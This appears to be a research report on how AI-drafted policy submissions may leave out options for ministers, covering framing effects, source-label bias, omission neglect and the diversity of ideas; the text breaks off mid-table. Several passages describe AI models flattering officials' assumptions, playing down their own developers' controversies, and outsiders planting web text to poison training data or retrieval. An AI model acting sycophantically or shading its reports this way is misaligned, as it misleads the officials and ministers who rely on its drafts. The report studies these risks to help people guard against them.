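That test had the models vote on survival with a single letter rather than answer a policy question. Wording had a smaller effect in a test closer to government work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and asked what a country should do. In the crisis and conflict scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The researchers changed some prompts to say that the country's survival was at stake and to mention a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions raised the share of nuclear recommendations by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models.

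The country receiving the advice made a bigger difference. Averaged across the models, 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea were nuclear threats or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent of those to the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Similarly, an assistant told that a paper is for the finance minister may usefully add information on costs, but it may also leave out options it associates with other ministers.

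Other parts of a prompt have mixed effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt framed the situation as coercion. The language of the prompt may matter less. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) ran a simulated maritime crisis in English and another language, and found that the choice of language had an average effect close to zero for Western models.

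The official also decides whether the model can add to the list. The nuclear benchmark's arms control prompts offered only two options, to cooperate with an agreement or not. When the researchers reran a few of these prompts with "None of the above" as a third choice, the models picked it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. An official who asks an assistant to choose between a loan and higher bills might miss a better answer, such as a loan on condition that lenders write off some of the debt.

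### The department that supplies the files

When an assistant retrieves documents, the department's files provide much of the material for a draft, and their labels can affect how the model uses them. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on texts that disagreed about a fact. Changing how a header described the source shifted the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9 (1.05 nats), while changing the order of the texts shifted them by a factor of about 1.3 (0.27 nats). The effect of order also varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and the amount of repeated text, so putting the most important document first is not a reliable remedy.

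Suppose a department files the regulator's case for a loan under "official assessment" and an academic's case for special administration under "correspondence". The assistant might give the loan more weight because of a filing decision made years earlier for a different purpose.

In its other main test, AlgorithmWatch varied the name attached to an argument. A model rated the strength of a short case for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.78 when the named source was KOF, an economics institute at the university ETH Zurich, and 0.58 when it was the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's explanation was that the foundation was very unlikely to have made such an argument.

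*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a companion paper by a co-author of the AlgorithmWatch report, lists all 26 test runs behind its source ratings. In the nuclear run, the argument scored 0.72 with no source, so the foundation's name lowered the score by 0.14 and the institute's name raised it by 0.06. But the model gave its ratings one after another in a single conversation, with its earlier answers in context, which may have exaggerated the contrast. In eight of the 26 runs, every source received the same rating. In October 2026, Loi withdrew his earlier estimates of the size of the effect.

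By then Loi had already run a better test, with preregistered methods and a separate request for each of its 2,976 ratings from six AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it came from the College Republicans. For a civil rights argument, the scores were almost the same, 0.74 and 0.72. A simple preference for one group would have produced the same gap both times. A better explanation is that the model rates an argument lower when it is unexpected from that source, though Loi says the study did not isolate the cause.

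This problem may persist in newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgments, found that changing the framing or the supposed source of an opinion affected five newer models much less than older ones. In Loi's test, however, the source barely affected the older GPT-4o but strongly affected GPT-6 Sol. The two studies measured different things, so both results could be right.

Loi argues that ignoring the source of an argument would throw away useful evidence, because an argument can be more convincing when it goes against its author's interests. If a lenders' association proposed that lenders write off part of the water company's debt, a minister should probably take the idea more seriously. A model might instead rate the idea lower because lenders seem unlikely to propose it, and a draft that keeps only the three strongest options would then leave it out.

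Departments also frame the evidence when they tell software how to sort it. In one of the methods that Turobov and Coyle tested, a program sent each document to a model separately and got back 57 overlapping themes. The researchers then wrote criteria for reducing these to nine, which took two more rounds. They concluded that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". A department that merges "insolvency" with "financial support" when it analyses a consultation could lose the option of special administration before anyone starts drafting.

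### The developer that builds the model

Developers influence drafts through training and system prompts. xAI once told its model Grok to "avoid giving any answers that are woke", according to Dunn. A government team that runs its own assistant can write such instructions too.

In the foreign policy tests, different models recommended different actions in response to the same prompt. In the escalation scenarios of the nuclear benchmark, the share of nuclear recommendations ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers. Models that were cautious on one subject were not always cautious on others. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did.

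Each model was also inconsistent. The researchers gave each model the same escalation prompts five times. On average, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks once could easily assume that the model would give the same answer again.

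Results also change between versions. An earlier test by the same group, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), found across 400 scenarios that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The newer benchmark found the lowest rate of nuclear recommendations for the United States. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary by two of the researchers before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, warned that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time. The paper that followed in August tested a different set of models and found nothing close to that. It did not attribute the problem to Chinese developers in general, since ERNIE, the model least likely to recommend nuclear options, is also Chinese.

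*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's December summary of the results, warns against using them to rank models for nuclear advice. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether models are more aggressive than officials. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which are well behind the strongest public models of December 2026. The models chose from fixed options, so the results are better evidence of how a model might rank a list of options than of which options it would include.

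Models from different developers may have a similar outlook. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with people in geopolitical simulations. The models chose different actions, but their explanations consistently favoured de-escalation and cooperation between countries, and rarely cited rivalry or the balance of power. A foreign ministry that asked three models for advice might get three different recommendations without a hard-line argument for any of them.

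An AI developer's interests could shape a briefing about that developer if its own model helps to draft it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) used 25 prompt templates to ask models about news stories on AI companies, and another model scored the language, content and completeness of the answers. Some models played down their own developers' controversies more than those of other companies. A briefing on whether to renew a contract with Google may therefore need extra checks if Gemini helped to write it.

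### Governments that set conditions

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order President Trump signed in July 2025, argues that ideological biases built into models can distort their output. It tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

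The order applies to what the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office turned the two principles into contract terms and told agencies to obtain documents from vendors about their models. Agencies can make exceptions for national security systems, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes, so the order may not cover some of the most consequential briefings.

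The order has little direct effect on lists of options. A model that always leaves out special administration can comply, provided that nobody designed it to leave that option out. The order also permits a slant that the official asked for, even though the minister who reads the draft may never see the request. It could even narrow some lists, because it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology, and a cautious vendor might train its model to avoid suggesting such policies.

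China regulates the content that AI services produce. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and, as Dunn reports, to respect "social mores, ethics and morality". The measures cover services offered to the public in China, but they may also affect foreign users if a company sells the same model abroad. Dunn writes that many British businesses, including high-street banks, use DeepSeek. A content rule could remove an option from a draft completely, whereas a procurement rule like the American one mainly affects which products agencies can buy.

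A particular answer is hard to trace to these rules. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Germani and Spitale, found that four AI systems agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China". In one example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85 per cent to zero, and the model cited Beijing's One-China principle. But a model trained to reject Taiwanese independence should also have rejected the statement when no source was named. Loi thinks agreement fell because the statement seemed implausible coming from a Chinese person, as with the Swiss Energy Foundation.

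*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) looks for state control in what models refuse to do. Its prompts include requests for help with a petition for or against voter identification rules, with versions about China and Ireland. An official would probably notice a refusal and could try another model. A polite draft that omits the politically sensitive option is a bigger problem because the official would see no sign that anything was missing.

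### Outsiders who plant text

Someone with no access to a model or to government can still influence a draft by publishing text that may reach the model. Dunn describes how people can create thousands of websites that few humans will ever visit, to get their opinions into a model's training data. This is cheap, and outsiders have practically no way to tell whether it has worked, because developers don't disclose that data.

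An assistant that searches the web can also find planted text while answering a question. In October 2025, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four popular chatbots hundreds of questions about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in five languages. Dunn reports that nearly a fifth of the answers cited Russian state media or sources that others have linked to Russian intelligence. The figure shows that such sources reach users regularly, but it doesn't measure how often planted text changed an answer, since a chatbot may cite state media to report what Russia claims.

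Outsiders may be able to influence a British submission without secret websites, by responding to a public consultation knowing that software may summarise the responses. For example, a lobby group for the water company's lenders could send in a paper titled "Independent review of the options" that covers only the loan and higher bills. If other models react to labels as Gemma 4 did, the title could make the draft more likely to include those two options.

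### What the principal can see

| Source of framing | Can the principal see it? | Who shares it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Only if the official provides it | Usually one team |
| Files and labels | Partly, if the draft cites its sources | Usually one department |
| The system prompt | Rarely | Everyone who uses that assistant |
| The model's training | No, though tests can reveal some effects | Everyone who uses that model |
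| Government rules | Yes, but not their effect on a particular draft | Users of every model the rules cover |
| Planted text | Only by checking the sources, and not if it was in the training data | Users of any model that reads it |

The prompt and the files probably have the most influence on how a single submission to a minister is framed. The official's assumptions shape the question, and a sycophantic model may repeat them in what looks like an independent view of the evidence. If the official asks how to keep the water company solvent and the assistant replies with a well-argued case for a loan, the minister may think that two advisers agree. This influence is also the easiest to check, because the government has the prompt and the files, or could keep them.

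Training is a bigger concern for the government as a whole, because a model's leanings, like its blind spots, affect every department that uses it. In the nuclear benchmark, the models most and least likely to recommend nuclear options differed by 15 percentage points, nearly twice the largest effect of the added sentences.

Prompts can also give different officials' drafts the same framing. Some guidance gives officials model prompts to copy. AlgorithmWatch warns that if officials all prompt chatbots in similar ways, the similar answers can look like a consensus. If departments used a central template to request "three ways to support" a failing company, they would all start by assuming that the company should survive.

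## Do officials notice what a draft leaves out?

Leaving an option out of a draft does little harm if a reader notices. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people notice omissions. Their results suggest that people usually underestimate how much a list leaves out, although knowing the subject helps. The evidence on AI-written text is newer, and hardly any of it involves senior officials.

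### The car that won't start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram of a problem's possible causes, for a car that fails to start. One group saw the full tree, which had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused.

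Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 8 per cent to "all other problems". If students who saw the tree without those three branches had noticed the gap, they should have attributed 47 per cent to "other", but they attributed only 14 per cent. They mostly blamed the causes they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

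| Who saw the shortened tree | Share "other" should have received | Share it received | Proportion of the gap they allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (starting, ignition and mischief missing) | 47% | 14% | 16% |
| 26 students (battery, fuel and engine missing) | 61% | 23% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics (starting, ignition and mischief missing) | 44% | 22% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for about two-fifths of the gap and the students for less than a third. But the groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

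In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Briefings list risks as well as options, so if the draft on the water company gives two ways the loan could go wrong and leaves out four others, the loan will probably look safer than it is.

Estimating percentages is an odd task, and some participants may have spread them across whichever lines they saw. If the researchers had asked a mechanic what was missing, the mechanic would surely have mentioned the ignition. However, the instructions warned everyone that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and the form had a line for the rest, whereas a submission to a minister rarely has a line for all other options.

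### Running out of ideas too early

Drafters who list the options themselves can also miss many of them without noticing. At the University of Oklahoma, the psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues gave students realistic problems and asked for possible actions. In one experiment, the students suggested 12 on average and rarely found everything worth considering. In another, substantial payments didn't help. *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987), by Gettys and colleagues, reported that people produced few of the good options available but thought their lists were nearly complete.

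Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, looked at whether experts do better. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting talented people. When each student ran out of ideas, the experimenter told them to keep going, because people in earlier studies had come up with more after saying they were finished. The students also had at least another week to think.

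The students averaged 26 distinct ideas each, about twice as many as the earlier students had produced on a different problem. The whole group produced 180, so the typical student found only about 14 per cent of them. The extra week added only about two ideas per person.

The 14 per cent figure understates how well the students did, because many of the 180 ideas were minor variations. When Engelmann and Gettys sorted the ideas into five broad categories, every student had covered at least four. Nine of the 12 had at least one highly rated type of action in every category. For the water company, forgetting a cap on the loan's interest rate would matter much less than forgetting insolvency procedures altogether.

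Expertise may not explain the good results. The same graduate students beat undergraduates on a second problem where their training was of little or no use, and they scored about twice as high on a test of thinking up unusual uses for things. General ability could account for both results. Engelmann and Gettys also cite research in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers thought of nearly as few possible explanations for a problem as non-experts did.

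### When a machine gives the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. It can cause an error of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. For example, a minister might approve a loan because the draft wrongly describes it as the cheapest option. It can also cause an error of omission, in which someone misses something because the machine didn't point it out, as when a minister never considers special administration because the draft doesn't mention it.

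*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a simulated flight task in which some students monitored the instruments unaided and others had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Both groups could see the same instruments, so the aid had made students worse at something they could do well without it.

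Experiments in government have mostly tested errors of commission, and their results are more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human expert in any of the three studies.

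In the second study, with 904 participants, people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency was about as strong when the advice came from a human as when it came from an algorithm. But the pattern did not appear among the 1,345 participants in the third study, the only one that sampled civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

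*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) did find selective use in an experiment that gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. The paper concludes that officers don't follow AI blindly and may correct some of its mistakes, but that favouring advice they already agree with limits how far a fair system could correct their own biases.

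These results are less reassuring about missing options, because participants in the Dutch teacher studies had the evidence against the advice in front of them. A draft that omits special administration contains nothing that contradicts its advice, and if the official hasn't thought of that option either, the draft will match their intuition.

### What slanted text does to readers

Several experiments have tested whether a slant in an LLM's text changes what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. Its suggestions affected the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

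A follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), found the same effect in two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Most participants didn't realise the suggestions were biased, and warning them didn't reduce the effect. This is a problem for any department that relies on a reminder in its guidance to "watch out for bias".

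Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a government decision in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. In one task, people played a mayor dividing money between public services, and could discuss the choice with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had a liberal or conservative slant tended to move their budgets in that direction, even when the slant went against their own politics. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

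Summaries can also influence readers unintentionally. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that people were 32 per cent more likely to say they would buy a product after reading an LLM's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. A private office that shortens a submission could have a similar effect if the summary keeps the case for a loan and omits the doubts.

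All these participants were members of the public, usually with little at stake and no advisers. In the first three experiments, the researchers also deliberately added a slant, probably a stronger one than an official would normally meet. These experiments show that people can adopt a view from an assistant without noticing, but they measured opinions and choices, not whether anyone noticed a missing alternative.

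Whether people think before asking for help may also matter. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people build an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from 31 funds, with the help of two assistants. One recommended funds. The other required people to write down their own plan and reasons first, then inserted comments into that text, including possible gaps in the reasoning.

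The assistant that commented on people's own reasoning fitted their thinking better and led to slightly better portfolios. The one that made recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. The study is far too small to settle anything about government, but it suggests a trade-off. Officials who start with the assistant's list may see options they would never have thought of, while those who write their own list first can compare the assistant's answer against it.

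### Checking every sentence and still missing the option

Official guidance usually tells staff to check what an AI assistant writes. Suppose a careful official checks the water submission, confirming the size of the loan, the effect on bills and the regulator's legal powers, following every citation and finding no mistakes. This check wouldn't reveal that the draft leaves out special administration, because it covers only what the draft says.

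Finding a missing option is a much less well-defined job than checking the claims in a draft. An official can work through 40 factual claims and stop, but nobody can say how many checks it takes to establish that no good option is missing. The official has to put the draft aside, ask what else the government could do, and look in places the draft didn't use, such as insolvency law or the files on an earlier rescue. An official with an hour left before the deadline will probably check the claims instead.

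A well-written draft may make officials feel that they don't need to search for other options. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports experiments in which people read accounts of legal disputes and predicted the verdict. Those who saw only one side's arguments leaned towards that side and felt more confident than people who had read both, even though they knew they had heard only half of the case. A one-sided story is easier to make coherent, and people seem to take that coherence as a sign that they know enough.

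LLMs are good at writing coherent accounts. A junior official who knows nothing about company insolvency may write a vague paragraph on it or leave a note that says "legal to advise", and either would prompt a question from a private secretary. An LLM is less likely to leave such a sign that something is missing, since it writes as smoothly about three options as about eight. Nobody seems to have tested this difference on briefings, so it is only a plausible worry, and some departments may find that a clearer draft makes gaps easier to see.

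### Losing the knowledge to spot a gap

In its paper on AI and policy making, the Institute for Government argues that officials will need expertise to correct and add to an LLM's first draft, but that they have traditionally begun to build that expertise by gathering evidence, summarising it and turning it into proposals, which LLMs now do quickly. An official who has never spent a week reading about failed utilities may not know enough to ask why the draft leaves out special administration.

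Research on fault trees offers some support. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject of a shortened tree were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still didn't allow fully for what was missing. The mechanics' results also support this. But Engelmann and Gettys' graduate students did well even on an unfamiliar problem, so a department might gain as much by hiring people who are good at thinking of alternatives.

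Data on whether using AI erodes skills come mainly from other professions. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. But officials reading an AI-drafted briefing need a similar skill, because they too must notice things that no machine has pointed out.

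The institute is at least as worried about junior officials who never gain the knowledge. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) tested this with 52 software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. Some who asked the assistant to explain ideas, instead of handing over the whole task, still learned a good deal. This was one short exercise, so it can't show what happens to a policy official over five years.

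The institute suggests keeping some basic tasks for junior officials, or finding them another way to learn, such as closer training by senior colleagues or time on the front line. It leans towards protecting tasks at first, while departments test the alternatives. In a shorter version of the argument, Computer Weekly's *Technology is changing and so should the civil service*, the institute's Jordan Urban adds that officials would build expertise more easily if they changed policy areas less often. The civil service was already losing knowledge this way before it had LLMs. An official who moved to water policy three months ago might overlook special administration as an option with or without an AI assistant.

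### Can ministers fill the gaps themselves?

The strongest counterargument is that several people read a submission, and some of them are expected to challenge it. The Institute for Government notes that senior officials and ministers typically question how officials reached a recommendation, both to check its quality and to bring out the trade-offs. Private secretaries add their own comments, special advisers look for omissions, and a minister such as Fallon may propose an option that nobody listed. Most of the experiments above tested people working alone, without this scrutiny.

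Extra readers can make it much more likely that someone notices a missing option. Suppose that a private secretary, a special adviser and the minister each have a 20 per cent chance of thinking of special administration. If they think independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each, it falls to about 14 per cent. The reply therefore works better when the readers know the subject than when most of what they know about water companies comes from the draft.

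The kind of question officials ask matters as much as how often they ask. Asking "Why is the loan better than higher bills?" can expose a weak argument, and a drafter should expect that question. But special administration won't come up unless someone also asks what the team ruled out or never looked at. If Obama's Afghan options had really differed from one another, he would have had much less reason to complain, even if a better one was missing.

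No published study seems to have given ministers, agency heads or their deputies an AI-written list of options and measured whether they noticed a gap. The closest evidence comes from studies of Dutch civil servants who judged a teacher and of police officers who used a mock system, and neither group had to think of alternatives. A direct test would be fairly simple. Two groups of senior officials could read the same submission, with the option of special administration removed from one version, and say what else they would want to see before deciding. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to run the test on submissions that people wrote.

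## When does an assistant widen the list instead?

An assistant can also suggest options that the ordinary process would miss. Policy teams often stop at a handful because each option takes hours to research and write up, whereas an assistant can outline twenty in a minute. LLMs can search more text than a team could read, as Fourie and colleagues point out, and officials can use them to question their own reading of the evidence. Ransom, in *Four potential positive uses of AI for government policymaking*, suggests giving LLMs the records of earlier policies. His example is regional inequality, which British governments had tried to reduce with 55 initiatives since 1975, more than any official is likely to remember.

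A minister can question an assistant without going through the department, and the assistant will argue for an option that nobody in the room supports. In November 1964, the paper making the case for withdrawal from Vietnam was unfinished partly because George Ball was busy with other assignments. A modern assistant could have drafted such a paper in an afternoon. Most groups in one of Paul Nutt's samples considered only one course of action, so even an unimaginative assistant could improve many real decisions by suggesting another.

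### More ideas, and often better ones

LLMs produce plenty of ideas, and many of them are good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from business students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, all for a product to sell to college students for $50 or less. College-age people rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was about 40 per cent for the students' ideas and 46 to 49 per cent for GPT-4's. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. The students' ideas scored about the same after an LLM had rewritten them, so better writing did not explain the gap.

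But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. Given the same prompt as the students, GPT-4 scored 0.585 on a measure of variety, compared with their 0.773. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it, so the ideas GPT-4 missed were not obviously a loss. That is more reassuring for someone who needs one good product than for a minister, because an option can look unattractive at first and still be the right one for a failing water company.

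A longer list adds variety, but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the nearest idea on a list by GPT-4o, a later model. When the list grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell by about 12 per cent and showed no sign of levelling off. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell by only 7 per cent.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and models for ideas for a fitness product, one at a time. The models' ideas were less varied than people's, including those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026. But when raters judged individual ideas in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), they found every model's ideas more original than people's,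 whereas Terwiesch and colleagues' raters had found GPT-4's slightly less novel.

Models can also search for combinations of options that people have already suggested. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) started with 31 ways to limit political manipulation by AI that members of the public had proposed, which allow over two billion combinations. Software tried many of these, using an LLM's estimates of how much harm each would seem to prevent, along with ratings of cost and public support. With all three factors weighted equally, it selected only a few cheap, popular measures. When preventing harm had the most weight, it selected many more. Because the estimates reflect perceived harm, they can suggest what to study but can't show what will work.

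The water company's eight options can be combined in 255 ways, including each option on its own. Many combinations make no sense, such as waiting while taking the company into public ownership, but a loan that depends on a debt write-down might be better than either the loan or the write-down alone.

### Finding options in documents

Special administration is already in the law, so an assistant only has to find it. The closest public-sector test of this skill is a field experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland, which Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*. The bank gave 143 staff either a document task or a data task, and a random half of each group used a tool based on GPT-4o.

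In the document task, staff answered questions about insurance companies' reports. Those with the tool scored 17 per cent higher and reported taking 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for those without it. People who had done badly on an earlier test without AI gained the most. But the tool's users did worse on questions that required collecting information from throughout a document. In the data task, they scored 12 per cent lower than staff without the tool and were no faster.

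The task in this experiment did not require anyone to suggest options, and GPT-4o is now well out of date. Still, the difficulty with scattered information is relevant to the water company, where the options may depend on price reviews, insolvency law and the files on an earlier rescue. The 17 minutes saved would widen the list only if officials used them to look for more options.

### Asking for unusual answers

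The wording of a prompt can recover some of the variety that models lose in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked models for several answers at once, with the probability of each. They traced the loss of variety partly to human raters. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to find the more typical text more helpful. Suppose training rewards typical text with weight α, and a second setting, β, controls how closely the model must stay to its original probabilities. Among equally good answers, each original probability *p* then changes to

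new *p* ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β)

The squared probabilities in the earlier water company example are the case where α equals β.

In creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. On simple questions with many right answers, such as naming an American state, the models gave more of the right answers without making more mistakes. But much of the benefit can come from asking for a list, even without probabilities. When people rated the difference between two jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for five at a time, and 3.01 for five at a time with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems.

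An official can also ask the model for only low-probability answers. With the earlier invented figures, asking for options below 10 per cent would exclude the loan, higher bills and tighter supervision, and leave special administration and the other four. In practice the model has to estimate its own probabilities, and some suggestions are rare because they are bad.

Terwiesch and colleagues tried other prompts on GPT-4o, which scored 0.679 for variety when it listed 100 ideas at a time. Giving it a different persona in each session, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised the score to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Random design constraints also helped. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the model to make its ideas "bolder" lowered the score to 0.575, partly because it added a scent to many of the products. An official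 would therefore probably do better to ask for the views of a lender, an insolvency lawyer and a customer than for bold ideas.

Such prompts may work less well in the assistants that governments use, which often retrieve documents. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply adding prompts for variety to a retrieval system gave unsatisfactory results. If all the files are about water prices, a better prompt may only produce more ways to change the price.

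### Combining models

Combining models can work very well or barely help. Terwiesch and colleagues mixed ideas from four developers' models and got a score of 0.763, statistically indistinguishable from the students'. The best of the four scored 0.756 alone, so mixing mainly removed the need to know which model to choose. A fifth model, o3-mini, scored 0.495 because it repeatedly suggested desk organisers.

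The most discouraging result comes from psychotherapy. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, gave 16 models the same 15 invented cases, seven of them written to allow different interpretations. Their score runs from 1, if all the answers are identical, to 16, if they are completely different. The 16 models averaged 1.69, compared with 1.43 for one model run repeatedly. The models all followed the same template, which probably made their answers look more alike, and the score doesn't show how much 16 therapists would have differed.

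*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does compare models with people. In 245 of 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers. The other eight pairs all included a small model whose output had become incoherent. Switching between versions of one company's model may be especially unhelpful. In a word-listing task, *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found an average vocabulary overlap of 90 per cent among Anthropic's models and 74 per cent across all the models.

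The best model also varies with the question. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored lists of answers from 18 models on variety and quality together. On a set of real chatbot requests, the best model overall scored 23.8 per cent of the maximum. Choosing the best model for each question would have raised the score to 33 per cent, but using software trained to predict the best model raised it to only 26.3 per cent.

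The Singaporean government already has a tool of this kind, Ideathon, which the Institute for Government says uses several models and lets officials adjust how creative the answers are. Adding a model from a second developer costs little and may well produce another option. If it adds nothing, that is weak evidence that the list is complete.

### Who should write the first list?

Officials who write down their own options first will have some that the assistant did not suggest. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that when people thought of ideas before using an LLM, their ideas overlapped less with its suggestions than the ideas of people who used it from the start. Those who thought first also wrote more ideas (an average of 5.6 versus 3.9), though this difference could be due to chance. The variety of ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

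The best time to start using an assistant may depend on the deadline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays based on documents. Under time pressure, those with an LLM from the start did best. With enough time, people who worked alone first kept up with those who had no LLM, while those with access from the start tended to do worse.

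How the assistant handles a person's idea also matters. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car parts and had car industry experts rate the results. Some participants wrote a short idea and an LLM rewrote it. Others used an LLM that offered facts and analogies, then asked questions to help them develop the idea themselves.

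Rewriting raised the average quality from 2.68 without AI to 3.11, but made people's ideas more alike. Questions raised quality to 2.96 and made the ideas more varied than people's original ones. People rated the effort at 60 out of 100 for questions and 41 for rewriting. An ordinary chatbot without special instructions preserved variety but hardly improved quality.

In a second experiment, with 640 people working on product ideas, questions again led to more variety than a single rewrite. But when the LLM developed ideas over several steps and people chose among its suggestions, variety was about as high as with questions. An official could therefore keep much of that variety by asking for suggestions in stages and choosing among them, instead of accepting a finished draft.

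| Approach | Number of options | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
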